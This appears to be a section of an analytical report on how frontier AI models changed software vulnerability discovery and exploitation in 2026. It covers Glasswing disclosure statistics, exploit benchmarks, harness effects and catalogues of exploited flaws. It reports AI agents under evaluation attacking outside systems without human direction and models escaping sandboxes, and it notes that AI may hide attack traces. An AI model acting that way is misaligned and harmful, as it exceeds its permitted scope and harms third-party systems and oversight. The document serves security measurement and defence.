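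These measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and there may be a great many. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic surveyed some Glasswing partners and counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Mosk's 13 firms disclosed about 8,900 vulnerabilities from April to September, including those that had nothing to do with the model. The two figures cover different organisations, and flaws in a company's private software would never get a record. Even so, the gap is so large that disclosures probably understate how much the model found. Mosk therefore treats the estimates as a lower bound on the effect on discovery.

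Volunteer projects may also be under more strain than large vendors. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger for open-source software gained nearly 12,000 findings between September and early November but only 15 fixes.

### Where outside researchers went

If a vendor's own staff can find flaws quickly, outside researchers seeking bounties may do better elsewhere. To test this, Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers from January 2025 to September 2026. All had been credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and Mosk calculated what share of each researcher's 2024 finds were in Glasswing firms' products.

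After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing products reported 57% fewer flaws in them than expected, judging by researchers who had never worked on those products. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' products. A researcher's chance of being active in a given month did not change, so Mosk concludes that people moved their efforts elsewhere rather than giving up.

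The 57% reflects specialists falling behind other searchers, many of them newcomers, rather than a fall in outside reports. Outsiders reported three times as many flaws in Glasswing products as before, and the number with a finder from the 2024 group roughly doubled. For specialists, the loss amounted to about one flaw every two years. Their relative output had begun to decline during 2025, before the launch, and Mosk acknowledges that this may explain part of the result.

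Researchers might also have left Chrome because Google paid less, even if Mythos Preview had found nothing there. SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* reports that Google lowered its bounties for Chrome flaws that spring. By March the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), and it changed the programme to favour findings that its own searches would miss.

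### Did attackers use the new flaws?

Mosk found no sign that the doubling of disclosures led to more attacks, which was a risk because publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as users. The share of Glasswing flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication started at 1.4% and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already using at the time of publication.

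The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. If attackers exploit 6 of 400 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.5%. If firms then disclose 800 and attackers still exploit 6, it falls to 0.75%. This seems to be what happened, because the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably relative to large non-Chinese firms. Attackers had apparently not been using the added flaws. Mosk does not conclude that the model prevented attacks, since that would require the number of exploited flaws to fall.

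Exploitation is rare, so these results are uncertain. In the twelve-month window, attackers exploited only 8 flaws in Chinese products within three months of publication, compared with 59 in Glasswing products. People also take much longer to notice attacks on Chinese products, many of which are home routers and cameras. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks on Glasswing firms but not a moderate rise or fall.

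The number of Glasswing flaws with public demonstration exploits rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Researchers kept writing exploits for the new flaws, which attackers mostly ignored.

### Are Chinese firms a fair comparison?

Before the launch, the average Chinese firm disclosed only 0.6 vulnerabilities a month, and only 99 of the study's 280 firms disclosed any during the whole year. Chen and Roth (2022) show in *Logs with zeros?* that when counts can be zero, estimates using log(1 + *N*) are not true percentage effects because they depend on the units of measurement. Adding 1 changes a small count proportionally far more than a count as large as Microsoft's.

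If every firm's disclosures doubled for a reason unrelated to the model, a Glasswing firm that went from 29 to 58 would gain 0.68 on Mosk's scale. A Chinese firm that went from 1 to 2 would gain 0.41, and one with none would gain nothing. The estimated effect of access would then be large even though every active firm had grown at the same rate.

The distortion is probably modest, because Chinese disclosures rose by only 23%. If the Glasswing firms had matched that growth, their scores would have risen by at most 0.2. Subtracting the full 0.2 from the main estimate would leave an increase of almost 80%. Mosk's Poisson model, which handles zeros without adding 1, gives a higher estimate. Using only the 27 named Chinese firms, which averaged five vulnerabilities a month, gives an increase of about 90%.

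China also has different disclosure rules. Since 2021, vendors have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. The firm effects absorb any constant difference in rules, but a tightening in spring 2026 would have lowered Chinese counts and exaggerated the model's estimated effect.

Mosk looked for such a change and found none. After the launch, Chinese vendors issued 62 CVE identifiers a month for their own flaws, up from 46. Independent issuers, which don't need a vendor's consent, also published more, and their share hardly changed. But the number of identifiers VulDB issued for Chinese products fell from 172 in April to 18 in July before recovering. That drop would have made the Glasswing firms look better in those months for reasons unrelated to any model. Mosk also concedes that public data could not reveal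 any flaws the authorities kept out of every database.

Finally, the Chinese firms did have other AI tools. Aspen Digital notes that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did well in tests of finding vulnerabilities, and that the UK's AI Security Institute put it only four to seven months behind the frontier. Mosk replies that comparing against firms that use other AI tools is the right way to judge what a frontier model adds. But the Chinese firms lacked OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of other American models.

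### The smaller effect against other large firms

The 26 large firms outside China, which include Oracle, Adobe and Intel, look like a better match because they are closer in size to the Glasswing firms and could use the public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The estimate against them is only 0.339, or a rise of about 40%, and the usual 95% interval runs from a 5% fall to a 107% rise.

One reason is the shorter window, which covers only two months after the launch, when many new discoveries were still under embargo. Mosk stopped this comparison in May because some of the 26 firms might have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June. In the comparison with Chinese firms, the monthly estimates for the first two months of access were also low, at 0.24 and 0.52 relative to the level two months before access, but they later rose to as much as 1.06. So the 40% may mostly reflect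 how early the effect was measured.

Some of Mosk's 26 comparison firms may also have had the model already, because Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations that got access at launch. Cloudflare, one of the 26, had run Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories by 18 May, according to trackr.live's *Glasswing, Mythos, Aardvark* (2026). Cloudflare disclosed no vulnerabilities in April or May, so it can't have reduced the estimate much. But if firms that disclosed more vulnerabilities also had access, the comparison would understate the effect.

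Oracle shows why it is difficult to extend the comparison beyond May. Its disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 719 a month from June to September, a steeper rise than at Google or Microsoft. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Oracle had begun releasing critical fixes monthly. Oracle was not a launch partner, but it may have received access later. If it had access to Mythos Preview, it belongs with the treated firms, and if it didn't, the model was not necessary for a very large increase.

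### Can thirteen firms support the result?

With so few treated firms, one unusual company could drive the result, and standard statistical tests may overstate its certainty. Mosk left out each firm in turn, and the estimate stayed between 0.691, without Google, and 0.872, without the Linux Foundation. Mosk also estimated the effect separately for each of the 13 firms and tested the average, which gave a 95% interval from about 40% to 240%. The effect is also above zero under most other methods for small groups. One of six versions of a further test gave an interval that included zero despite a reported p-value of effectively zero, and Mosk does not explain the mismatch.

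Selection is harder to deal with. Anthropic may have picked firms that were already about to invest heavily in AI searches, and their disclosures would then have risen anyway. Mosk found no significant difference in trend between the two groups before the launch, but the estimates for three to six months before access ranged widely, from −0.48 to 0.03, and a test with 13 firms has little power to detect a gradual divergence. With data going back to January 2024, the trend for Glasswing firms was almost 2% a month steeper than for the Chinese firms, though adjusting for this lowered the main estimate only to 99%. None of these checks can detect an investment that happened to begin in the same spring.

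At least two firms made such investments. Google built a harness around its own Gemini models in early 2026 and later added other companies' models. The number of Chrome flaws that Google found itself rose from 16 in the 15 April update to 100 in the 5 May update, but SecurityWeek could not establish which model had found them. Microsoft built a harness in which more than 100 AI agents, running on several models, search for flaws and debate them (Microsoft, 2026). In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), Microsoft attributed its larger updates to years of investment and said they were "not driven by any one model". It also said it had not changed its criteria for deciding which flaws to fix, so looser criteria are unlikely to explain the increase. Google and Microsoft made two thirds of the Glasswing firms' disclosures from June to September.

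### What came with access

Glasswing partners got usage credits and a reason to assign engineers to the work along with the model, and publicity probably drew more outsiders to the same products. Other models also became available during the study, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in late June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore the newer Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations, largely Glasswing members, after a shutdown of about two weeks. The large increases over the summer may therefore be partly due to Mythos 5.

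Mosk's estimate combines all of this. If parallel trends hold, it measures how a firm's disclosures changed when Anthropic admitted the firm to the programme, including the effects of the credits, staff time and attention that followed. This is useful to a government or company deciding who should get early access. The estimate does not measure how many more flaws Mythos Preview finds than another model on the same budget, because Mosk has no data on how much any of the 280 firms searched.

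## Controlled tests with a fixed target or budget

A controlled test can hold constant the search effort that Mosk could not measure. Researchers choose the software and limit the time, tokens or money each model may use. Many also know which flaws the software contains, so they can count the flaws each model misses.

### Building exploits

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index. Scores on the index had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

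That spring, some people had concluded that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributes the confusion to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and to both models already scoring close to the maximum on several older benchmarks. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from newer, harder tests.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Each model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It then has 300 turns to gain as many of 16 abilities as it can, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Programs check each ability with V8's usual defences switched on.

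Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with any flaw in the same harness, though one did with two flaws in a proprietary harness. *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that the Haiku, Kimi, MiniMax and GLM models mostly failed to gain useful control of memory inside V8's sandbox. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gained that control but rarely escaped the sandbox.

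*ExploitGym* (2026) covers much more software, with 898 patched flaws: 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel and 520 in other programs. In the main test, models had two hours per flaw and the defences were off. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 for 120 and Opus 4.6 for 15. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, so Mythos Preview exploited between 25% and 30% of those that do.

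Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is much smaller on ExploitGym than on ExploitBench. This may be due to the defences, since Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably get past V8's sandbox. It also broke into another 69 ExploitGym targets without using the flaw it had been given. The benchmark counts these as failures, even though an attacker could use any flaw that works.

Anthropic's Firefox trial shows the largest gap between two of its own models. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 built 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181. They did not disclose Mythos Preview's number of attempts, but it would have to be about 90 times Opus 4.6's, or tens of thousands, for the two success rates to be equal. Anthropic itself also ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though ExploitBench's creators checked its results and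 transcripts.

### Where newer models stand

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI considers it modestly better than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the multi-step attack tasks in CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also has a private test in which models must find flaws in open-source programs and then try to exploit them. Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80% of cases, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

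In this test in July, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. Two such models could produce almost the same number of CVE records even though one would be much more useful to an attacker.

Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its cybersecurity tests and was well ahead of Opus 5 on most of them, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices Mythos 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost Glasswing partners.

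### A budget in tokens, actions or dollars

A fixed budget makes models easier to compare, but it can also understate what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

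AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests that limit each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, the institute estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months under this limit, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, but without it they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

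Even with the limit, Mythos Preview always solved all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. In longer simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still have improved with more. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a low limit makes progress look slower than it is.

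The unit of the budget can also change which model performs best. XBOW tests models on web applications with known flaws, and a model passes only if it demonstrates a working attack within 80 actions, such as running a script. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller when XBOW limited the number of actions. Mythos Preview did far better when XBOW compared the models by output tokens, but it was not the best model for the money. Ziegler concluded that letting a cheaper model try several times might sometimes be better.

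A month earlier, XBOW (2026) had reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. If both articles describe the same version of the test, Mythos Preview also missed about 10%. XBOW called the version with source code "dead" after testing GPT-5.5, so that version is of little use for measuring newer models.

### Finding known flaws again

In June, Epoch AI knew of no public test of how well models find flaws in source code that still left the best ones much room to improve. Several new tests have appeared since.

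*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 CVEs that AISLE's system had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Each model received the vulnerable files and had to find the flaws. A larger model then judged whether each report described the right code, cause, attack and consequence.

GPT-5.6 Luna found the most flaws, 65 of the 95 (68%) in four passes. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62, and the weakest model, Mistral Small 4, found 38. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of OpenSSL and curl. When given a short briefing on the code, every model missed the same 11 flaws, nine of which were in C.

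The repeated passes test the simple model of discovery given earlier. On average, a single pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. Results from repeated passes were also more alike than they would be if each pass had an independent chance of finding each flaw, and using different models helped more than repeating one. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes by GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128.

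HoF-Bench can't show whether Mythos Preview is better at discovery than these models, because no frontier model took part as a finder. The models were also given the files to examine, a median of 911 lines, whereas in a real search they would have to find those files first. The test includes only flaws that AISLE's system had already found, so the 68% is not a share of all the flaws in those projects. AISLE's staff built the test, but they released the data and the models' raw output.

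The security company depthfirst made models search much more code. Its *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) describes 910 flaws in 253 examples, where the median main repository has 2,169 files. The company keeps the examples private and cuts off the models' internet access. It also discarded examples where a model named the CVE or reported the flaw without reading the faulty file, since the model had probably memorised the answer.

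To estimate precision, depthfirst needs files in which it knows about every flaw. It picks popular projects and looks for files where someone reported a flaw and nobody reported another for at least nine months. It then assumes that any other flaw a model reports in such a file is false. If *π* is the share of files that originally contained another flaw, and *Q* is the share in which nobody has reported one since, the chance that a quiet file still contains one is

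1 − (1 − *π*) / *Q*

If *π* is 10% and *Q* is 92%, the chance is about 2%, which would hardly affect the precision estimate. depthfirst assumed *π* was 10%, but nobody knows the true value, and at 30% the chance would be 24%. The surge of old flaws in 2026 is a reason to worry about this assumption. However, depthfirst's researchers also reviewed the unexpected findings from the first few runs by hand, and their corrections changed the measured precision by less than 5%.

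On dfbench, models that found more of the known flaws tended to have lower precision. GPT-5.6 Sol kept searching and reported many plausible problems that a security expert would not have thought worth reporting. Gemini 3.6 Flash often stopped after one or two ideas, so it missed more flaws, but a larger share of its reports were correct. A developer could therefore make either model look better by publishing only the measure on which it did well.

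### The cost of a confirmed flaw

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested flaws that were not yet public. They ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on about 150 files from a program that companies use to route requests to AI models. After review, they had 265 distinct vulnerabilities. The table shows some of the results. A report counts as unconfirmed if the reviewers rejected it, remained unsure or could not complete a demonstration.

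| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | Unconfirmed reports | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Opus 4.6 | 65 | 20.3% | $1.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

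GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws than GPT-5.5 at less than a tenth of the cost per flaw. In two runs, GLM-5.3 found the most, 160 of the 265, and 38 flaws were found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde did not test any version of Mythos.

These costs cover only the models' search for flaws. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs an hour to check each report, every confirmed flaw costs at least another $100. Saving a dollar on the model then matters much less than avoiding false reports. Each model filtered its own findings before reporting them, but this also discarded about 10% of the real flaws the models had found.

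*Revelio* (2026) reports a search for memory flaws that found 19 previously unknown ones for about $300, or $16 each. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost much more, at several hundred dollars per finding. But OpenBSD's developers had audited their code for decades, so the difference in cost is weak evidence of which model is better value.

### Model or harness?

Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave four models the same code with three levels of help. The first was a minimal prompt, and the second was a detailed prompt with a list of flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms. The third added a map of how the program's functions call each other and where data flows.

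| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

The numbers are confirmed flaws per run. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave severe flaws more weight, the prompt and map together improved Gemma's score by 86% and GPT-5.5's by only 2%. The map helped only Gemma, and the other three models did better with the detailed prompt alone.

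GLM-5.1 found 38% as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt and 83% as many with the detailed prompt. But GLM-5.1's cost per run rose from about $13 to $71 and its share of unconfirmed reports doubled, so part of the improvement came from more searching. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and some models' results with the minimal prompt changed by as much as a third between runs.

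The harness had an even larger effect in *The History Is the Detector* (2026), which tested models on the encryption library wolfSSL. Opus 4.8 located 15 of 64 known flaws when run in Anthropic's harness but only 3 when run in one from the payment company Visa. GPT-5 mini, a much smaller model, located 33 when run in the researchers' own harness. Some harnesses also discard flaws before any model can judge them. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a file that six harnesses dropped before the model saw its code, five of them without notice.

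### Do the tests agree with the counts?

Both kinds of evidence indicate that many models can now find real flaws cheaply, but they seem to differ on how much better Mythos Preview is. In XBOW's test, it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. In Firefox, it found about eight times as many of the flaws fixed in April as all the other AI models in the pipeline.

The two results may be compatible. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which Opus 4.6 finds 82 and Mythos Preview finds the same 82 plus 8 more. Before any fixes, Mythos Preview would find about 10% more flaws than Opus 4.6. If developers first fixed the 82, Opus 4.6 would find none and Mythos Preview would find 8. Opus 4.6 had already searched part of Firefox, so a modest difference in ability could have produced a very large ratio between their counts there.

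The tests may also understate the difference, because they mostly use flaws that someone has already found. Being much better at finding very obscure flaws would add little to a model's score. According to *SWE-Test* (2026), a model gets no credit for reporting a real flaw that is missing from the answer list. This could happen often, since *PROBE* (2026) reports that frontier coding agents find different bugs from those that maintainers fix.

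Memorised answers can inflate test scores. HoF-Bench's CVEs are public, and a model may have read about them in training. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) instead uses flaws from bug bounties, penetration tests and internal engineers, but one of its two sets has only 40 cases, so each case changes the score on that set by 2.5 percentage points. An advantage of counting new discoveries is that a model can't have memorised the public record of a flaw that nobody had reported.

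Public records also depend on which reports a project's maintainers accept. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 265 flaws, almost two per file, and maintainers told them that the models usually overstated severity. A project as strict as curl might accept far fewer.

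## Records of vulnerabilities used in attacks

The closest public evidence of how often attackers use models to build exploits comes from catalogues of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Tests of exploit building only show what an attacker could do with a model, and CVE records don't show how often attackers do it because most people who report flaws want them fixed.

### Two catalogues of exploited flaws

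CISA keeps the best-known list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, mainly to tell federal agencies what to fix. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that created the catalogue, limits it to flaws that carry significant risk to the federal government.

According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update, to be listed in the agency's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. Failed attempts count as exploitation, as do attacks on a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable computers and publishing demonstration code don't count.

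SC Magazine's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations* reports that CISA adds a flaw to its list within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation. But the evidence may arrive long after the first attack. Outsiders can't always check it, because some listed flaws appear to have no public reports of exploitation, according to SecurityWeek.

VulnCheck's catalogue is much larger than CISA's. It gained 884 flaws in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026) and 495 in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable computers as decoys and saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

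Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who is looking for exploitation. Patchstack was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws, more than any other organisation, and CISA was first for 19. Garrity links a jump in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and two other firms assigning many more CVE identifiers to flaws in WordPress plugins.

Both catalogues count flaws rather than victims, so neither total would change if attackers used AI to break into ten times as many companies through the same flaws.

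### How many flaws do attackers use?

Google Threat Intelligence Group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up from just under 11. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

Exploitation nevertheless grew almost as fast as disclosure. Google's monthly average of exploited vulnerabilities rose by about two thirds, while the monthly average of CVE records in Epoch AI's data rose by 79% over the same period.

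Most of the growth came from n-days, flaws that attackers exploit after a patch is available. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was available. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), so n-days must have risen from about 2.5 to 7. August had 22 zero-days, and without it the monthly average would have been about 9.

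Google's researchers told Greig it was "possible" that attackers were using AI to analyse patches and exploit the flaws those patches fix, but did not say what share of attacks involved this use of AI.

VulnCheck found a smaller increase. Its catalogue gained 10% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while CVE records grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Both sources may be right, because VulnCheck's data end in June and Google's include August, a busy month. VulnCheck's figures for 2026 will also rise as late evidence comes in.

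### Do attackers favour the flaws that AI finds?

Garrity combined two lists of vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities (1.3%). Garrity compared this with a rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and concluded that AI discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

The two percentages measure different things, though. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed set of flaws that attackers have used so far. The 1.4% is the 495 flaws added to the catalogue, many of them published in earlier years, divided by the number of new CVE records. Of the roughly 35,000 records published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited only about 0.6% within 31 days.

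The Next Web points out that many of the AI-found flaws were also new, since Project Glasswing and similar programmes began only in April and May. Attackers may therefore have used AI-found flaws more often than other flaws of the same age. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%.

In Google's data, flaws likely found by AI appear more serious on average. Half of the flaws Google considered likely AI discoveries allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network. Google also rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries Medium Risk and 39% Low Risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others.

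By these ratings, about 3% of the flaws in each group were above Medium Risk. Attackers seem to prefer flaws in that range, since Google rated 75 of the 141 exploited flaws High Risk, but AI-found flaws were no more likely than others to fall in it. Google thinks the ratings differ largely because researchers often point their AI agents at critical infrastructure.

In one case, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. Google called such cases an early indicator, not an established trend. The attackers had the published details, so the case doesn't show that they could have found the flaw themselves.

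The 1.3% has the same limitation. It measures how often attackers use flaws that someone else found with AI and reported. If criminals find a flaw with AI and a victim later discovers the attack, the CVE record is unlikely to credit an AI system.

### How soon do attacks follow?

Public figures on the speed of attacks seem to contradict each other. Lbath and colleagues cite the Mandiant figures below from the security firm's annual report.

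| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record published | CISA lists the flaw | Median of 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Garrity | CVE record published | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Mandiant | Patch released | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 |

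A negative number means the attack came before the patch. Suppose attackers use a flaw for a year before the vendor learns of it. The vendor then releases a patch and a CVE record, and CISA lists the flaw the same day. Lbath and colleagues would record 0 days, while Mandiant would record −365.

Mandiant reports a mean, so a few flaws used long before their patches can lower its figure sharply. If attackers first use five flaws 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 days after their patches, the mean is 3.4 days and the median is 3. If they had used the last flaw 60 days before its patch, the mean would be −9.6 days and the median would still be 3. A few long-running secret attacks could therefore explain much of the recent decline in Mandiant's mean. The largest part of the fall, from 63 days to 5, happened before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

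Lbath and colleagues include only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, so their median is much shorter than VulnCheck's. They found that CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day the record was published, with no trend. But CISA's listing dates may not reveal a change in attackers' speed. If attackers took three hours instead of three days to exploit a flaw, and victims still took four days to notice, CISA would list the flaw at about the same time as before.

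VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, but a small change in the mix of old and new flaws can move this median by weeks because few flaws are close to it. Attackers exploited about 40% of the 495 flaws within 31 days, so only about a tenth fell between day 31 and the median at day 80. The share that attackers exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, which suggests slower attacks.

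Public exploit code hasn't appeared sooner either. Lbath and colleagues found that it appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

### Are defenders ahead, or are attacks hidden?

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady timing. Defenders may have dealt with more flaws, and more severe ones, at the same pace as before. Alternatively, attackers may not yet use AI systems at scale, or may use them in ways the catalogues don't capture. The public records aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

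The first explanation fits Mosk's finding that a surge of disclosures at Glasswing firms did not lead to a measurable rise in exploited flaws. A vendor that finds and patches a flaw before anyone else knows about it removes an opportunity for attackers, but only on systems where users install the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, so attackers still had many targets.

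The second explanation is plausible because published demonstrations are ahead of the recorded attacks. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours of receiving public patches. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public at the time of each release. Confirmed incidents show that some attackers have used AI agents, but no source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to these agents.

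It may also be too early to see the attacks. An older study, which Lbath and colleagues cite, found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. At that average, an attack that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would become public in mid-February 2027.

Attackers may also have had little need to find new flaws because they could still get in through old ones. Half of the flaws in VulnCheck's latest figures had been public for at least 80 days before the earliest evidence of exploitation.

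Later evidence could help decide between these explanations. If attackers were secretly using many of the flaws published in 2026, the number of those flaws known to be exploited should keep rising through 2027, by more than the equivalent number rose for earlier years. If defenders were ahead, it should rise much less.

### Discoveries that stay secret

Suppose a vendor and a criminal group use the same model, and each finds 100 different flaws. The vendor discloses all 100, while the criminals keep theirs secret and use five in attacks, of which victims notice two. The CVE List gains 102 records and the exploitation catalogues gain two, although both groups were equally good at finding flaws.

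Intelligence agencies and companies that sell spyware also have reasons to keep flaws secret. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google attributed 42 zero-days from 2025 to particular groups. Commercial surveillance vendors were involved in 15 of these, more than state espionage groups for the first time. Ransomware gangs seem to have private exploits too. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks first came to light through zero-day exploitation. About a third of the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

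Some vulnerabilities that attackers find in secret come to light through luck or detective work. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes an exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it in a mass attack, but Google stopped them. Lbath and colleagues report that attackers were trying to exploit a PHP flaw in October, before its embargo ended.

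AI labs can also learn about offensive ability that a count of CVE records would not reflect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked outside systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Hugging Face, which was one of the targets, independently confirmed this. Such an attack is much stronger evidence of offensive ability than hundreds of CVE records for flaws that nobody exploited, but it may add little to the count because companies that run online services often fix flaws without requesting CVE identifiers.

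CVE counts can therefore understate what attackers can do. They can also rise while attackers become weaker, because when a defender finds and fixes a flaw that criminals were keeping secret, the count goes up but the criminals lose a way to attack.

### Will AI attacks become harder to see?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* examines six sources of evidence about attackers' use of AI and argues that several may deteriorate over the next few years.

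| Evidence | Who has it | Why it may become less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests | Governments, AI companies, evaluators | Models outgrow the tests |
| Defenders' searches and test attacks | Security and AI companies | Commercial interests shape what they publish |
| Open-source attack tools | Anyone | Developers may stop releasing them |
| Criminal forums | Researchers and security companies | Criminals may move to private channels |
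| Investigations after attacks | Victims and the firms they hire | AI may get better at hiding its traces |
| Logs of hosted models | AI companies | Attackers may run models themselves |

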